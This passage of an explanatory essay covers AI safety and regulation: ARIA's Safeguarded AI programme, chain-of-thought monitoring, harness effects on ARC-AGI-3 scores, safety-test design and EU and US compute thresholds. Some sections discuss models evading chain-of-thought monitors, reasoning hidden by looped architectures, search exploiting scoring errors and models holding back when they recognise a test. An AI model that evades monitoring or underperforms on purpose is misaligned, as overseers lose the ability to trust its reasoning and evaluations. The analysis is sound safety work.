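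ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled the development of specialised machine learning for the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. It had already funded up to five teams to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected none of them, because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

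In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the money went to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on using gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues.

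The results ARIA describes are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now building and testing products with companies. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't yet show that a powerful AI can run a supply chain with a useful safety guarantee.

The changes leave the most ambitious claim largely untested. They don't show that the approach is impossible, since ARIA attributes them to unexpectedly fast AI progress and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The best evidence so far comes from conventional software. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. Writing the proofs took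 a great deal of skilled work, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce.

### Whether research on neural networks carries over

Symbolic checks don't remove the need to make the network itself safer. Much of the research on that problem assumes that future AI will resemble current AI. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called advanced AI "prosaic" if developers could build it with roughly the techniques they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If developers do build advanced AI this way, researchers can already study many of the relevant problems.

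A hybrid can be "prosaic", since tree search, proof checkers and code interpreters are all familiar techniques, though people sometimes use the word to mean "purely neural". Whether safety research carries over to a hybrid depends more on what the new part does.

A chatbot with a code interpreter is a fairly easy case. If training has made the language model less likely to help with a cyberattack, the model should also be less likely to write a program for one. Developers still have to test the combination, because running a program can do damage that a written answer can't.

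Search can cause a different problem by finding rare errors in the network that scores plans. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is terrible but gets a top score. This will rarely matter if the system considers only one plan. A search through 50,000 plans will find about five of these, and the system may choose one because of its high score. Testing the network on typical plans would therefore make the whole system look safer than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same general concern about imperfect measures of harm, which can become unreliable when a system optimises for them.

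Marra and colleagues consider it an open question when guarantees for individual components extend to the whole system. Ammann is also unsure whether current alignment methods will keep working through large advances or paradigm changes. The prosaic assumption is useful for choosing what to study, but it can't show that a method tested on one design will work on another.

### Reasoning that people can read

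Some researchers think language-model agents are easier to oversee than other AI systems because they do much of their reasoning in text. A person or another program can read this "chain of thought" and may notice a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has said that monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

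A language model's chain of thought offers less assurance than explicit symbols in a logic program. In DeepProbLog, the answer has to follow from the symbols by the stated rules. A language model can reach its answer in a different way from the reasoning it writes, because no rule requires the answer to follow from that reasoning. But a chain of thought can cover almost any subject, while a logic program can use only the symbols its designer supplied.

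In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and the company still rated Astra as better aligned overall. OpenAI said it was taking the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

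The finding weakens the argument that language-model agents are safer because people can read their reasoning. That readability isn't fixed, and it can decline while other measures of safety improve. The usual labels wouldn't reveal the change, since both models are neural networks that can use symbolic tools.

Future designs could make monitoring even harder. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried most that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

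## Whether to assess the model or the whole system

GPT-6 Astra's test results also depend heavily on the software around it, called a harness. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model, the ARC Prize Foundation reported its results on ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, which the foundation set by testing about 500 members of the public.

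ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long ("compaction").

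Suppose Astra works out on its fifth move that touching a yellow square opens a door. With the Standard harness, it has to write this down or risk having to rediscover it, whereas the Provider Adapter keeps its earlier reasoning available.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
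| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize scores only one run. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level.

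Neither harness included a solver or code interpreter, because ARC Prize leaves such tools off unless it declares them. Calling Astra neurosymbolic or deep learning therefore wouldn't distinguish the 62.7% system from the 99.9% one.

Astra recorded the games in a compact symbolic shorthand of its own, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a third harness, PRO-LONG, it could also run code, and it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols in a maze game with guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter.

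### Which score is fair

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across models because every model gets the same interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Custom harnesses warrant caution. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the first score evidently came from what people had built into the harness for that game.

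OpenAI objects that a generic harness can handicap a model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before Astra's launch, examines the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products.

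Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

That distinction is sensible, and the adapter seems acceptable under it. The stronger criticism is about how OpenAI presented the result. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and a footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize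 called it a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Later results suggest that the gap isn't limited to one model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%. The adapter scores would be more useful to a buyer who plans to run a model in its maker's own software, and the Standard scores to a researcher comparing how well models perform with minimal help.

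### What a safety test measures

The same problem is more serious in tests of dangerous abilities, because a weak harness can make a model look safer than it is. A result applies to the model with the tools, number of attempts and safeguards used in the test.

The number of attempts alone can change the result considerably. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If each attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have reached 96% within four. Many of its failures must therefore have been on tasks that it repeatedly couldn't do. The four-attempt figure is the right one for judging an attacker who can easily try again, and the one-attempt figure for someone who gets only one chance.

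Test scores also depend on reasoning effort. After the launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on a test using recent software vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy. That score would be a better guide to what OpenAI's staff, or someone who stole the model, could do than to what customers can do.

OpenAI ran its main cyber tests without production safeguards, the filters and monitors that protect the public version. This is the right way to estimate what could happen if the safeguards failed, but the results don't show what an ordinary user can do, because the released version refuses requests to build working exploits.

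Safeguards need their own tests. In an internal test of unsafe behaviour while using a computer, Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% alone and 4.3% with Auto-review, a system that checks proposed actions. Astra's rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. With Auto-review, Sol's failure rate was within two percentage points of Astra's without it. A report needs results for both the models alone and the complete systems to show how much protection Auto-review provides and how much depends on it working.

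### When the system improves after the test

A model can become more capable without any change to its parameters. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it completed all the levels with a harness that Nvidia built. TNW doesn't explain how much the harness depended on knowledge of the games, so the gain may not carry over to other work. But Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, couldn't have included the harness in a safety test of the model, because Nvidia built it later.

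OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new agentic systems as well as new models. It also requires a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model makes the earlier report out of date. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better ways of using the model.

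Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to test a model with the tools and scaffolding it will have in use, and to match the skill of realistic attackers. They also agree to update their safety report if new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with mandatory duties.

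Companies that make these commitments can test the harnesses they know about and leave a margin for better ones, but nobody has a reliable method for deciding how large the margin should be. A jump from 30.2% to every level is much larger than most testers would have allowed for.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model is holding back during a test, giving it better tools won't correct the result.

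### What counts as an AI system in European law

The EU's AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. AlphaGo's networks would be models, and the program that combines them with the search would be the system.

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.

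The definition doesn't require a neural network. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two routes to inference: machine learning from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge or a symbolic representation of the task. An expert system that diagnoses diseases from hand-written medical rules can therefore be an AI system.

The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This boundary is unclear because people also write the rules of expert systems. It seems to depend on whether the program derives new conclusions from the rules or only carries out fixed steps. The ProbLog alarm program probably counts as an AI system, but a rule that moves an email to the spam folder when its subject contains a certain word doesn't.

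The European Commission tried to clarify this in non-binding guidelines published in February 2025. They exclude four groups of software from the definition: some established methods of mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple statistical predictions. Their example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses a standard search and a hand-written formula for judging positions.

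That describes early versions of Stockfish quite well. The current version, which uses a trained network to judge positions, would probably be an AI system even though it still depends on search. The guidelines don't explain very convincingly why a program that searches through millions of chess positions infers less than an expert system that applies a few hundred rules. This hardly matters for a chess program, because the Act's strictest duties apply to uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. But it would matter if an employer ranked applicants with a hand-written search program and claimed the same exemption.

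### Rules that count training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many kinds of system. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). Developers must document these models and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

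The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities, its number of users and the tools it has access to. Developers of models in this group must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

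California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets a higher threshold. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for many tasks, if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

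New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, combined the same 10²⁶ threshold with a minimum spend on training compute. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027. In both states, the threshold applies to the computation a developer uses to make a model, not the computation used to run it.

### A small network with a large search

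Suppose a company trains a language model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²³ in total. That is about 3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than 1% of California's.

The company then builds a search system around the model to find security flaws in software. For each target, the model writes 10 billion tokens of possible attacks, and an ordinary program tries them on a copy of the target and keeps those that work. At about two operations per parameter per token, the model alone uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations per target. After 50,000 targets, it has used 10²⁵ operations on searching, over 30 times as many as on training.

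| Rule | Does it reach this system? |
|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties | Only if the company sells it for a listed use or in certain regulated products |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably, since the model generates text and exceeds 10²³ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | No |
| EU designation by the Commission | Possible, if the model's capabilities justify it |
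| California and New York frontier rules | No |

If the search made this system as good at finding flaws as a much larger model, the main thresholds would not cover it. Jones's experiments with Hex showed that search can sometimes replace a great deal of training.

The result could change if the company trained the network on the successful attacks. Under the AI Act's recitals, computation used to generate synthetic training data counts, so the 10²⁵ operations spent on searching would arguably push the model over the European threshold. The same search would not count if it only served customers. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data separately, and the total would be well below its 10²⁶ threshold anyway.

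Another problem is that when a company builds a harness around someone else's model, the duties attached to the model stay with the original developer, who may not know that the harness exists. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and writing a harness uses no training compute. The company may still have duties as the provider of an AI system.

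These rules don't depend on whether the security system is called "deep learning" or "neurosymbolic", but the role of training does matter. A program built entirely from hand-written search and rules has no training compute, so it could never cross a compute threshold however capable it became, and in Europe it might not count as an AI system.

### Compute thresholds or capability tests

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. The developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can notify regulators early and prepare safeguards during training. The AI Act requires notification within two weeks once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. A capability test has to wait until there is something to test, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally.

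Compute is also hard to misreport by accident, and a model can't lower its measured compute by deliberately underperforming on tests. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. Testing every model for every dangerous ability would be much more burdensome.

Compute only loosely predicts what a system can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its definitions each year. But updating the number won't account for computation spent during use. Counting that in a meaningful way would be difficult, because a chatbot answering billions of easy questions uses an enormous amount without becoming more dangerous. Computation per task would be more relevant.

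Capability tests measure the danger more directly and can include the search, tools and safeguards. But they are slower, their results depend on the testers' skill, and they may miss a dangerous ability simply because the harness is poor. For example, OpenAI would have seriously underestimated Sol's ability to learn new games if it had relied on the official harness.

It makes sense to use compute to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. European law partly works this way, and it also lets regulators designate dangerous models that used less compute. The hypothetical security system shows why designation matters. For designation to work, regulators need to learn about unusually capable small systems in some other way, perhaps through incident reports or outside testing, because these systems fall below the compute threshold.

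Test reports would also be more useful if they gave results for both a minimal harness and the strongest one available, along with the tools, number of attempts, cost and safeguards. Even a spending limit can matter. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's written policy caps each run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost over $17,000. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, it couldn't have completed any of the runs behind the two scores.
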